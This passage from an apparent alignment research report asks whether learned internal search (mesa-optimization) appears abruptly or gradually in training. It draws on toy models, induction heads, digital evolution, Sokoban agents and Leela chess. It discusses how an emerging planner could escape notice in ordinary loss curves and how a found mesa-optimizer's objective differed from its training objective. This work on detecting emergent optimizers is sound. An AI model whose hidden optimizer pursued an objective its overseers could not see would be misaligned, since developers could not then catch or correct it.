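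The transition disappears, or nearly does, when only one subcircuit is left to learn. Singh and colleagues got the same result from a three-part version of the toy model, which kept its plateau with one part clamped and lost it with two. This is good causal evidence that interaction between parts produced the jump. The match with the toy model is imperfect, because clamping one subcircuit made the drop two to four times shorter, while in the equal-parts calculation above its length hardly changes.

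The experiments also showed that copying the right word can be hard to learn, although earlier explanations had concentrated on finding the word and treated copying it as easy. When the researchers increased the number of possible labels, copying became much harder to learn and the whole transition came later. Increasing the number of image classes also delayed the transition, but by slowing the matching step. Anyone who lists the parts of search could make the same mistake by assuming that the selector is trivial.

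Barez and colleagues read this study somewhat differently. They emphasise that many induction heads develop gradually and contribute additively, and they attribute the sharp change to the combined effect. The heads' contributions do add up, and with the strongest head removed, the others still reached about 98% accuracy. But the loss also dropped suddenly when Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one second-layer head, so adding up many heads can't be the whole explanation. The three interacting subcircuits explain more of the results.

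Related work suggests that parts that work together needn't form at the same time or in a single jump. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the problem to three trainable numbers and proves, under simplifying assumptions, that they always pass the halfway mark in the same order. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) found several phases, each with its own circuit, on a harder task where the network had to infer a rule from examples instead of copying. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, networks first settled on a simpler way of using the context and then moved rapidly to the best one. There was evidence that the simpler solution delayed the better one. Search would probably compete with heuristics in much the same way.

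### When training rewards only the complete strategy

Induction heads copy, and do not generate or compare candidates. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) test the argument more closely in *The Depth Ceiling*. They gave networks a planning task with no reward for a partly correct method. The network sees a star-shaped graph, in which several equally long branches leave a central node. It also sees the name of the node at the end of one branch, and must output the first node on that branch without writing out intermediate steps. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the right branch from the others. Each network trained on branches of only one length, so it couldn't practise on shorter ones.

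A small transformer typically learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which amounts to guessing a branch. It then either found the full strategy and reached perfect accuracy on new graphs, or memorised the training graphs and did not generalise. It could find strategies that needed three steps of look-ahead but not four, and making the network larger didn't help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which started with their earlier training, reached five steps.

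Language models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than chance, but models trained on five-step problems could solve some problems of those lengths without further training. Language models like these could therefore carry out the longer computation, but they couldn't discover the strategy for it when training rewarded only the final answer.

This supports the claim that coordinated planning is hard for gradient descent to find, but it also exposes a weakness in using that claim to defend step 1. If the parts of search are useless until they are all in place, the most likely result may be that training ends before any search forms. The networks that do search may then be mostly those whose training offered an easier route, such as practice on short problems before long ones, and search could well develop more smoothly that way.

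It is also doubtful whether the small transformer was searching in this report's sense. Its attention patterns suggest that it worked backwards from the named node to the centre. Only one path runs in that direction, so the model may never have compared alternatives.

### Depth-first search

Depth-first search involves choosing among alternatives. It moves from each node of a graph to an unvisited neighbour, and when it reaches a dead end, it goes back one step and tries another branch. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi prove several results about how transformers can carry out this procedure.

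The first concerns layers. A layer's size here is its number of attention heads times its width times the precision of its numbers. On graphs with N nodes and many connections, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows at least as fast as N², while a two-layer transformer can manage with N log N. For a thousand nodes, that is roughly a million against ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. This doesn't rule out using one layer, but adding a second greatly reduces the size needed.

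The two layers work much like an induction circuit. The first copies information from each token to the next. In the second, one head promotes unvisited neighbours and another more weakly promotes going back, so the network goes back only when no unvisited neighbours remain.

Further layers let the network look ahead. For every k of 3 or more, there is a k-layer transformer with a look-ahead horizon of

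1 + 2^(k−3)

The horizon is 2 steps for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five and 9 for six. With a horizon of 5, the network prefers an unvisited neighbour from which the target is at most 4 steps away. It doesn't compare the distances to the target from the neighbours that pass this test, so it can miss the shortest path.

These results are about what weights can do. They support the idea that efficient search needs parts in different layers that work together, but they don't show that training would produce those parts, suddenly or otherwise. The horizon formula even suggests that the parts could develop gradually, since each extra layer repeats the same kind of step and roughly doubles how far the network can search.

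Ma and Sojoudi also analysed how the two-layer network trains. The relevant weights grow with the logarithm of training time, and the error on new graphs eventually shrinks as a power of training time. Neither jumps late in training, but the theorem covers only the later part of training, so it doesn't rule out an early jump.

The experiments used graphs with 16 nodes and tested the network on 64,325 situations that can arise during a search. Moves back to the previous node became correct after about 100 training steps, and most forward moves after about 800. The last moves to become correct, after about 360,000 steps, were forward moves from a node that also had a connection back to the node the search had just come from. In these cases, both heads gave votes to the wrong node. The network's first choice changed when one steadily growing quantity in its weights overtook another. Someone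 who recorded only whether the first choice was right would see these moves become correct late, although the weights had been changing smoothly throughout.

A part can also fail to switch on. When every trainable weight began at the same value, a common software convention left the backtracking head with no training signal, so in exact arithmetic it would never have switched on. Rounding errors or random sampling of the training data were enough to switch it on.

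This proves that a network can learn a search procedure smoothly, but it doesn't refute the coordination argument, because the training set-up removed most of the need for coordination. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer in advance, much as Singh and colleagues clamped theirs. The training data also included the correct next move at every point of a complete search, so the forward head and the backtracking head could each learn from separate moves.

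The trained network also writes out each node as it visits it, and reads its own output to keep track of where it has been. This search happens in text, so the inference from smooth training doesn't cover it. A network searching internally would have to keep that record in its activations, and would get no feedback on its intermediate moves.

### When the argument holds

Coordination between parts gives good reason to expect a transition if three things are true of the training run.

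1. The loss depends on the parts roughly as a product, so that improving one does almost nothing while the others are weak.
2. At least three of the parts start out weak. With two, the rise can take up most of the time, and a part that already exists for another purpose doesn't count.
3. The network learns one version of the mechanism, or several at the same time. If it learns many versions at different times, their separate jumps can blur into a smooth curve.

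Singh and colleagues' networks seem to have met all three conditions. The first is the most doubtful for search. A maze network that can predict only whether the next junction is a dead end predicts very poorly, but it would still make fewer mistakes than a network that can't predict anything.

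## Checking whether search could be built up in useful steps

Step 1 of the inference fails if search can form gradually by even one route, and three are plausible. A network could learn to look one move ahead, then two, then three, becoming more accurate with each extension. It could combine parts it already learned for other purposes. Or it could acquire many small planners for different kinds of problem, each with little effect on the average loss. The last two routes may still involve sudden changes, but an ordinary training record would not necessarily show them.

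### Looking one move further at a time

Even the simplest look-ahead seems to need all four parts of a search mechanism, but a network gets two of them with almost no training. A maze network that outputs a direction scores every direction and picks the highest, so it has a list of candidates and a selector before it has learned anything about mazes. It still has to learn to predict which corridors are dead ends and lower their scores. In the product model, the rise takes up about two thirds of the learning time when a mechanism has only two weak parts, so this first stage need not look abrupt.

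This stage may not count as search. A rule that lowers a corridor's score when the next junction is a dead end compares predicted results, but it is also very close to a heuristic. If anything, this supports the case for gradual formation, since a network could move from a heuristic to search without crossing a clear boundary.

Suppose the turn rule's mistakes lead to a dead end one junction away in half of cases, two away in a quarter, three away in an eighth, and so on (these numbers are invented). Looking one junction ahead removes half of the mistakes, and each further junction removes half of those left. If gradient descent takes twice as long to learn a correction that is needed half as often, the successive extensions take 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time. The share of mistakes remaining after t units is then about 1/(t + 1), which falls smoothly with no plateau.

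Adam would probably change the timing. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a small network on two unrelated problems, one ten times rarer in the data, and the rarer one took only about twice as long to learn. Extensions of look-ahead might then follow each other at fairly even intervals. Either way, the average error would decline steadily. Sorting test mazes by the distance to the dead end would show the network mastering the shallow ones first and the deeper ones later, and the curve for each distance could be gradual too.

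### Partial credit in the product model

Look-ahead can grow this way because a poor predictor is still worth something. Partial credit is the reduction in loss that a component earns before the other components are in place. The product model had almost none, which is why its plateaus were so long. With three parts, it can be added like this:

loss = ½(1 − x₁x₂x₃)² + c(1 − x₁) + c(1 − x₂) + c(1 − x₃)

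Here c is the direct gain, the amount by which the loss falls for each unit of strength a part acquires, whatever state the others are in. The credit stops when a part reaches full strength at 1. If all three parts start at the same value u, they grow at the rate

du/dt = u²(1 − u³) + c

When each part starts at 0.1, the help it gets from the other two is only 0.1² = 0.01. A direct gain of 0.05 therefore makes learning six times as fast at the start. Ignoring saturation, the time a part takes to grow from 0.1 to 1 becomes

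(1/√c) × [arctan(1/√c) − arctan(0.1/√c)]

which is about 4.2 for c = 0.05, compared with 9 for no direct gain.

More time is saved where the plateau was longer. Three parts that start at 0.01 take 5.8 units of time instead of 99, and four parts that start at 0.1 take 6.4 instead of 49.5. So a very long plateau requires parts that are almost useless on their own, which is a much stronger condition than working best together.

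But learning still accelerates. It takes a far larger gain to make the curve look smooth than to shorten the plateau. The last two columns of the table below include saturation.

| Direct gain per part | Time from 0.1 to 1, ignoring saturation | Share of the total improvement that the parts earn alone | Fastest growth of a part, relative to the start | Fastest fall in loss, relative to the start |
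| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.0 | 0% | 33 times | about 1,060 times |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 21% | 6.3 times | 39 times |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 35% | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 62% | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 80% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |

There is no natural threshold for "smooth". If it means that the loss never falls more than twice as fast as at the start, the direct gain must be about 0.75. The parts then produce four fifths of the total improvement independently, so they could fairly be described as separate heuristics that also combine well. With a gain of 0.05, an engineer with frequent checkpoints would still see a slow start and then a steeper drop. But the product would take about a third of the learning time to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, instead of a fifth, so the change would be less like a transition.

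These figures assume equal parts and a constant gain, which real networks won't have. For search, c is unknown and presumably depends on the task. A dead-end detector is clearly useful without the rest of a planner, but a component that tracks which branches the network has explored may not be.

### What happened when researchers removed partial credit

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, directly tested the importance of partial credit in artificial evolution. The experiment used digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. A program that computed certain logic functions ran faster and so left more copies. The hardest function, EQU, takes two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they agree. Computing it required at least five uses of a simpler operation,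 and the shortest version the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. An output with even one wrong bit received no reward.

The researchers varied which of the eight simpler functions also earned a reward.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- |
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
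| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that earned every reward. When only some of the rewards for simpler functions were missing, EQU evolved at least once under every combination. The populations therefore needed some useful steps on the way, but no particular simpler function was necessary.

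EQU itself still appeared abruptly. The first program to compute it differed from its parent by one mutation in 19 of the 23 successful populations, and by two in the other four. Lenski and colleagues examined one lineage in detail. EQU appeared there at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 instructions destroyed it. The program also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. A test for EQU alone would have failed after each of the first 110 changes and then succeeded completely, missing the smaller steps that tests of all nine functions would have shown.

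Unlike a gradient descent step, a mutation replaces a whole instruction at once, so some of the abruptness comes from the size of the smallest possible change. Evolution can also take harmful steps. The mutation just before EQU in that lineage disabled a simpler function and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half, yet EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation. Gradient descent mostly takes steps that reduce the loss and would be unlikely to take one like this, so it probably depends on partial credit at least as much as evolution does. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that small transformers couldn't learn more than three steps of look-ahead when training gave no reward for a partly correct method.

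### Joining parts that already exist

The mutations that produced EQU could be small because most of the components it needed already existed. A language model might acquire search in a similar way. Stories and reports describe what follows from people's actions, so learning a predictor of consequences would help the model predict text. Learning an evaluator would help it predict reviews and exam marks. Search might then require only a connection between the two.

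In the product model, if every part except one is at full strength, the last part starts to grow immediately, as it would if the total loss were the sum of the parts' losses. With a step size of 0.001, it goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2,200 steps, about 1% of a 200,000-step run. This would be a transition by most standards, but the expected plateau would not come before it, because the loss would have been falling all along as the parts improved for other reasons.

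*Physics of Skill Learning* describes a small experiment of this kind. A network received 32 bits and had to answer three questions about them: whether the first two bits contained an odd number of ones, whether the next two did, and whether all four did. Knowing the first two answers makes the third easy. The network began improving on the third question right after mastering the other two. When the researchers replaced the third question with one about four unrelated bits, the network learned the new question much later. Learning the parts therefore made the combination easier to learn, but the network still learned the combination quickly once it began.

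This is close to a worst case for gradual learning, because a network that uses only three of the four bits can do no better than chance. A partly built planner would rarely be so useless. But the experiment shows that being built from useful parts and being learned gradually are separate properties, which are sometimes conflated in the case against abruptness.

The best evidence about the order in which language models learn skills and combinations of them comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Liu, Sun and colleagues propose the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that use them. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form or putting a word in capitals. The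 other 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

In 54 of 76 cases, the combination appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. All three involved the task of giving a word's first letter, so they may reflect something odd about that task. The order of appearance was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be an identical order). It was much less similar when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

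This supports the idea that language models build complex skills on simpler ones, but it doesn't show whether the combinations appeared suddenly. The checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart. Induction heads formed over about 2.5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' models, so a change that fast could start and finish between two checkpoints. The analysis also counted a part and a combination as being in the expected order if both first passed the threshold at the same checkpoint. And only exactly correct answers counted, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. Liu, Sun and colleagues say they were interested in the order of the tasks, not the sharpness of the change.

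One of their results suggests that joining parts is a separate skill. They predicted a model's accuracy on a combined task throughout training from its accuracy curves on other tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions were fairly good when those other tasks included combined ones. With simple tasks alone, the average error grew by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it grew for every model. The curves for simple tasks apparently lack some information about when the model will be able to combine them. If search forms by joining a predictor and an evaluator, someone who tracks only those two parts could likewise miss the moment when the network connects them.

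A record of such a run would show the separate parts improving, perhaps over most of training, and then a change in whatever depends on the connection between them. That change could affect the aggregate loss a lot or hardly at all, depending on how often planning helps on the training data.

### Many small planners

A network might learn one way of comparing options for chess positions, another for train connections and another for steps in an algebra problem, without ever acquiring a general planner.

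If 200 such planners form one after another over 100,000 steps, each taking 500 steps and lowering the loss by 0.05% of its starting value, the loss falls by 10% in a nearly straight line. The loss curve has no unusual change at any point, even though each planner formed abruptly. Tests for each domain would show 200 separate jumps, but only if someone had chosen the right 200 tests. The planners could also improve gradually, and then even those tests would show nothing sudden.

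Arithmetic in language models seems to work like this, though with heuristics in place of planners. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of the performance. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. No single neuron determines the answer, but their small contributions together favour the correct answer.

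Nikankin and colleagues then examined one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, every 10,000 training steps. The share of the final heuristic neurons already in place rose gradually. At every checkpoint, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. They conclude that the heuristic mechanism emerged steadily rather than abruptly.

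That conclusion is better supported for later training than for the beginning. They started at step 23,000 of 143,000 because it was their first checkpoint with good arithmetic, so they did not observe how the ability began. Individual neurons could also have changed abruptly between checkpoints. The study does establish that a mechanism with many additive pieces can keep growing through most of training. A collection of planners might grow in the same way, but each planner needs more internal coordination than a neuron that recognises a range of numbers.

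### When one strategy replaces another

A network's training curve can depend on which strategy it learns, even on the same task. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words in a text. During ordinary training, some attention heads specialised in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This specialisation appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The changes still looked sudden when the researchers used continuous measures, and when they plotted the changes against the distance the weights had moved.

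They then trained the model with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. The grammatical structure did not form. The loss began to drop earlier, at around 6,000 steps, but then declined far more gradually. The model seems to have relied on more distant words and general subject matter instead. This worked less well. After 100,000 steps, the loss was 2.02, compared with 1.77 for the ordinary model, and accuracy on the grammar test was 67% instead of 74%.

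So the same kind of network could learn the same task with a gradual curve. But the study doesn't show that the grammatical structure can form gradually, because the penalty prevented it from forming and the model learned something else. Similarly, a network might learn either a planner that forms abruptly or a set of heuristics that forms gradually. In that case, a gradual curve would be some evidence for the heuristics.

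Chen and colleagues also tested how well the penalised model filled in a hidden word when it could see only a limited number of words around it. The model improved suddenly, first for long stretches of text and then for shorter ones, while its average loss fell smoothly. The ordinary model seemed to improve at all lengths at once, though the researchers note that its checkpoints were further apart at that stage, which may have hidden differences. The penalised model's loss is therefore a real but much smaller case of the pattern in the invented example of 200 planners.

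### The view that there is no cut-off

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) argue most directly that search has no clear starting point, in the essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization*. They expect a network to contain "a complicated stack of heuristics" that borrows elements from search procedures, rather than a distinct search module. They compare this to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who has no time to explore many lines and relies on habits formed by years of doing so. On this view, current language models already do some internal optimization, and there is no point at which a model goes from none to the full ability.

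Several of Hobbhahn and Peigné's reasons concern the structure of transformers, including their limited depth. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so if each layer carried out one step of a standard tree search, a network with n layers could take only n steps. Hobbhahn and Peigné think such a network would do better with heuristics. Depth is less restrictive than this suggests, because a layer can do the work of more than one step. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, six layers are enough for a look-ahead horizon of nine. Limited depth restricts how far a network can search, but it doesn't prevent a shallow search from forming suddenly.

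Search also requires repeating the same operation, and an ordinary transformer can't send its activations back through the same layer during a single pass. It would need a separate copy of the operation in each layer, which is a poor use of limited space, according to the essay. The weights are also crowded because networks store many features in superposition, and this should favour compressed heuristics that do several things at once.

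A commenter thought these two points were inconsistent, because if superposition lets a network do so much at once, it has room for a copy of a search step in every layer, especially when a general search process would reduce the loss on many tasks. One of the essay's authors replied that copying still seemed unlikely to be the best use of the space, but was very uncertain about this. The commenter's point seems at least as strong as the original one. Even so, repetition gives some support to the idea that search forms gradually. If each layer has to learn its own copy, the network might well learn to look one step ahead before two. According to the essay, its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence, in which the same weights run repeatedly.

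The commenters also disputed whether transformers avoid repeated procedures. The essay predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items under a weight limit) will not rediscover the standard step-by-step solutions. One commenter replied that this depends on the size of the problem, and that a network with more layers than the maximum weight would probably learn such a solution. The author answered that such a result would change their view "quite a bit".

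Another reply cited studies in which transformers seemed to perform something like gradient descent on examples in their input. In one, a 12-layer transformer matched the accuracy of a separate small network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps. In another, a probe recovered the solution more accurately from later layers, as one would expect if each layer refined the previous layer's estimate. The author considered this evidence inconclusive. If it is correct, ordinary transformers can run repeated procedures, although fitting a curve to examples differs from comparing plans.

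The most important disagreement for the question of abruptness is whether different tasks share search circuits. Hobbhahn and Peigné predict that GPT-3 uses different circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, even though one tree search could handle both. A commenter expected some general-purpose problem-solving circuits that many parts of the network call on. A shared circuit would be much easier to see forming because it would improve many abilities together, while separate circuits could appear at different times with little effect on the average loss. Comparing the circuits for two such games would be a good test of whether they are shared, and the essay suggests experiments of this kind.

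The argument has two weaknesses as a case against step 1. The first is that it defines search loosely. The grandmaster's habits are a product of earlier search, but according to the essay itself, the grandmaster is not optimizing in that one second. A network with only such habits would not generate and compare candidates, so it would not contain internal search as defined earlier. Some of the smooth path from "no search" to "full search" therefore consists of mechanisms that are not search.

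The argument also compares different models more than different moments of training. Hobbhahn and Peigné suggest that GPT-2 does a little internal optimization, GPT-3 a little more and GPT-4 more still. That could be true even if each model acquired this ability within a few thousand training steps. They also accept that behaviour related to search could jump sharply. The essay makes it plausible that finished networks differ in how much they search, but gives much less reason to think that the amount grows smoothly within a single run.

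### A gradual handover of control

In *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, an optimizer replaces memorised answers wherever it is simpler, and this could happen in very small steps. Suppose a planner takes 500 bits to describe, memorising the answer to one maze takes 10 bits, and specifying a group of mazes takes 50 (again, invented numbers). The planner and its first group together take 550 bits, so the planner becomes the simpler option once it gives the right answers on more than 55 mazes. After that the network already has the planner, so extending it to another group adds only 50 bits, which is less than the 60 bits needed to memorise six answers. The planner would start replacing memorised answers late, then spread in small steps as it became more reliable.

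The training loss might show none of this. The planner can take over only where it gives the same answers as the memorised policy, so accuracy on those training mazes stays the same throughout the handover. Accuracy on new mazes could rise, but only as fast as control passes to the planner. So anyone who uses the grokking account to argue that search forms abruptly can't also assume that its formation would be obvious from the network's behaviour.

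## Comparing with networks in which search was found

Search should form abruptly if its parts are useless alone, but it could form gradually if it can grow in useful steps. We can check this against the training histories of networks known to search. For each network, we need to know how researchers established that it searches, when the search formed, how often they examined the network during training, and whether an ordinary performance curve showed the change. Few studies cover all four.

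### A Sokoban agent with readable plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens actions that lead to reward. The network had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. But its design, DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), suits planning because its activations form grids that match the 8-by-8 board, and it runs the same three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a tick.

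The researchers trained probes to predict later events at a square from the 32 activations at that square in one layer. One kind of probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from which direction. Another kind predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it is unlikely to have computed the plan itself. The probes for the agent's movements had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.84 on the four directions. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) Similar probes that were given only the contents of the square scored 0 on three directions and 0.23 on the fourth.

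Across the whole board, the probes' predictions formed connected routes. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Some disappeared when they turned out to be blocked, or when two led to the same target.

A network may not use information that a probe can read from it, so Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then used the patterns their probes had learned to change the agent's activations, marking the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the correct direction. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

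| Layer edited | Agent takes the long way | Same edit with random patterns | Box takes the long way | Same edit with random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied a lot between trials, but the learned patterns did better in every layer.

In the last test, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which added 15 ticks of computation. Its plans became more accurate during those ticks. They also built levels in which the tempting first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra steps to do so when it had length 14. A search that works backward from the far end of the corridor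 would show this pattern.

Together, these tests are strong evidence of internal search as defined earlier. The search is also goal-directed in a modest sense, because it favours game positions in which the boxes reach their targets.

### When the plans formed

Training lasted 250 million transitions, each a single move and its result. Bush and colleagues examined a checkpoint every million transitions for the first 50 million. They trained new probes at each checkpoint because the probes predict the agent's behaviour, which kept changing.

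Bush and colleagues report that the plan representations "largely emerge at the start of training". At 50 million transitions the probes still scored somewhat lower than they did on the finished agent, so the representations seem to have improved slightly over the remaining 200 million. Whether the representations emerged through a sudden change depends on how steep the early rise was, and Bush and colleagues give no figure for that.

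The probe scores are also an imperfect measure of when planning began. Early in training, an agent moves mostly at random, and nothing inside it could predict those moves well. The scores would therefore rise as its behaviour became more regular, even if it were only acquiring heuristics. The editing experiments would help show when planning began, but the researchers ran them only on the finished agent.

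A second measure is further evidence that the agent plans. At each checkpoint, Bush and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve only with five thinking steps. This number rose over the same period as the probe scores, and so did the agent's ability to improve its plans while standing still. An agent that used only heuristics would gain little from the extra time.

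The analysis compares the probe scores with the benefit from thinking, not with the usual solve rate, so it doesn't establish whether the ordinary performance curve showed the change. A steep early rise in the solve rate wouldn't identify search anyway, because the solve rate also rises as an agent learns to avoid corners and walk around walls. The benefit from thinking is the difference between two solve rates at the same checkpoint, and two agents with equal solve rates could differ greatly on it. A developer could have measured this benefit without looking inside the network, but would have had to think of the test.

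### The weights of a similar agent

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another DRC network, trained on Sokoban for 2 billion steps. They traced the search to particular weights, so researchers can ask when each part formed.

The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the activations store the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box down" channel means a box on that square will go down. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square at different times. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels, and by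 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels.

Small grids of weights called kernels compute each square's new value from its neighbours. Plan-extension kernels lengthen a route by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Separate kernels add turns, but they are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight. Walls produce negative values, and the same kernels carry these back along a failed route until an alternative becomes stronger. When the researchers forced the values at the walls near a dead end to be positive in one level, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

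The winner-takes-all mechanism chooses between routes. When two directions compete at a square, each channel suppresses the others, and only the strongest stays active. After the researchers removed the connections between two competing channels, two equally good routes both stayed active.

These pieces correspond fairly well to the generator, predictor, evaluator and selector of a search mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, when no examples existed. Its objective differs slightly from the training objective. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't represent a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because it connects first. When the researchers started it with a 13-square route and a 7-square route that each lacked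 two squares, it chose the longer one.

### How sharply the selector formed

Taufeeque and colleagues followed the winner-takes-all mechanism through all the saved checkpoints. They measured the average weight connecting each direction's channels to themselves ("self") and to the channels for other directions ("cross"). A working selector has a positive self weight and a negative cross weight. They combined the two into one measure:

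(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The measure stayed near −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers call this a rapid phase transition.

However, the measure exaggerates the change, because it equals +1 whenever the self weight is positive and the cross weight is negative, even if both are tiny. The first two rows of this table are invented, and the last uses the approximate strengths at the end of training.

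| Self | Cross | Self − cross | Combined measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.002 | −1 |
| +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.002 | +1 |
| +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +1 |

A tiny change in the weights can thus move the measure across its whole range, while later growth to hundreds of times that size doesn't affect it. Taufeeque and colleagues report that both weights were near zero before the change and that their strengths kept growing afterwards. Their result is good evidence that the selector took on its final form early, but much weaker evidence that most of its strength appeared between 10 and 19 million steps.

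The length of the run also affects how sudden the change looks. Nine million steps are 0.45% of this run but would be 3.6% of a run as long as Bush and colleagues'. They are also nearly half of the training up to step 19 million. If the researchers had stopped training soon after that, the same change would have looked gradual.

### Assembly in stages

Taufeeque and colleagues state that the extension kernels and the winner-takes-all kernels emerged in distinct phases. If so, the network's search developed in stages, each of which might have been abrupt.

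Such an order is plausible because a network that can extend routes but not choose between them would still do well wherever only one route works, and a selector would then help with the remaining conflicts. In the product model, the last part starts to grow immediately, without a plateau, if the others already work. Search could therefore form through a series of fairly quick changes, each useful when it arrived, without one large jump.

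But the measurements they report track only the winner-takes-all mechanism. Even these don't fully isolate it, because the kernels that extend a straight route also connect a channel to itself and so contribute to the self weight. The researchers found path channels, extension kernels and a winner-takes-all pattern in four more networks with different random starting weights. This suggests that training reliably produces this design, but it doesn't show that the parts always form in the same order. I think staged assembly best explains the Sokoban evidence, but nobody has yet timed all the stages.

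As in the other Sokoban study, the timing analysis includes no comparison with the solve rate, so it is unclear what a developer looking only at the solve-rate curve would have seen at step 19 million.

### Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

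"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board. The most informative square was the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the equivalent drop was from 50% to 37%. A probe of the network's activations also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

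This showed that the network looked ahead, but not that it compared alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) came closer to showing search. Information about moves as far ahead as the seventh (counting both players' moves) affected the network's choice, though only weakly at that distance. In 609 puzzles chosen to study alternative lines of play, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other.

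All this work concerns the finished network. There seems to be no published study of when Leela's look-ahead formed, so Leela can't yet serve as evidence for either gradual or abrupt formation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a plateau in playing strength followed by a steep rise, but across the layers of one trained network, not across training. When each layer was used to choose moves, strength rose only from 993 to 1,117 Elo between layers 5 and 11, then jumped to 2,268 by the final output.

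The same work gives a reason to distrust performance curves. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had found the correct move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead still worked normally in these positions, but a bias toward safe moves in later layers overrode it. When the researchers adjusted the network's activations to counter that bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A network could therefore acquire look-ahead before its move accuracy fully reflected it.

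Leela also differs from the Sokoban agents in how it learned. Its move-choosing part was trained to predict how a tree search would divide its exploration among the possible moves. It therefore learned look-ahead by learning to predict the results of search. This is relevant to Scientist AI, which would have to predict people and systems that plan, but less relevant to a predictor whose data rarely depend on planning.

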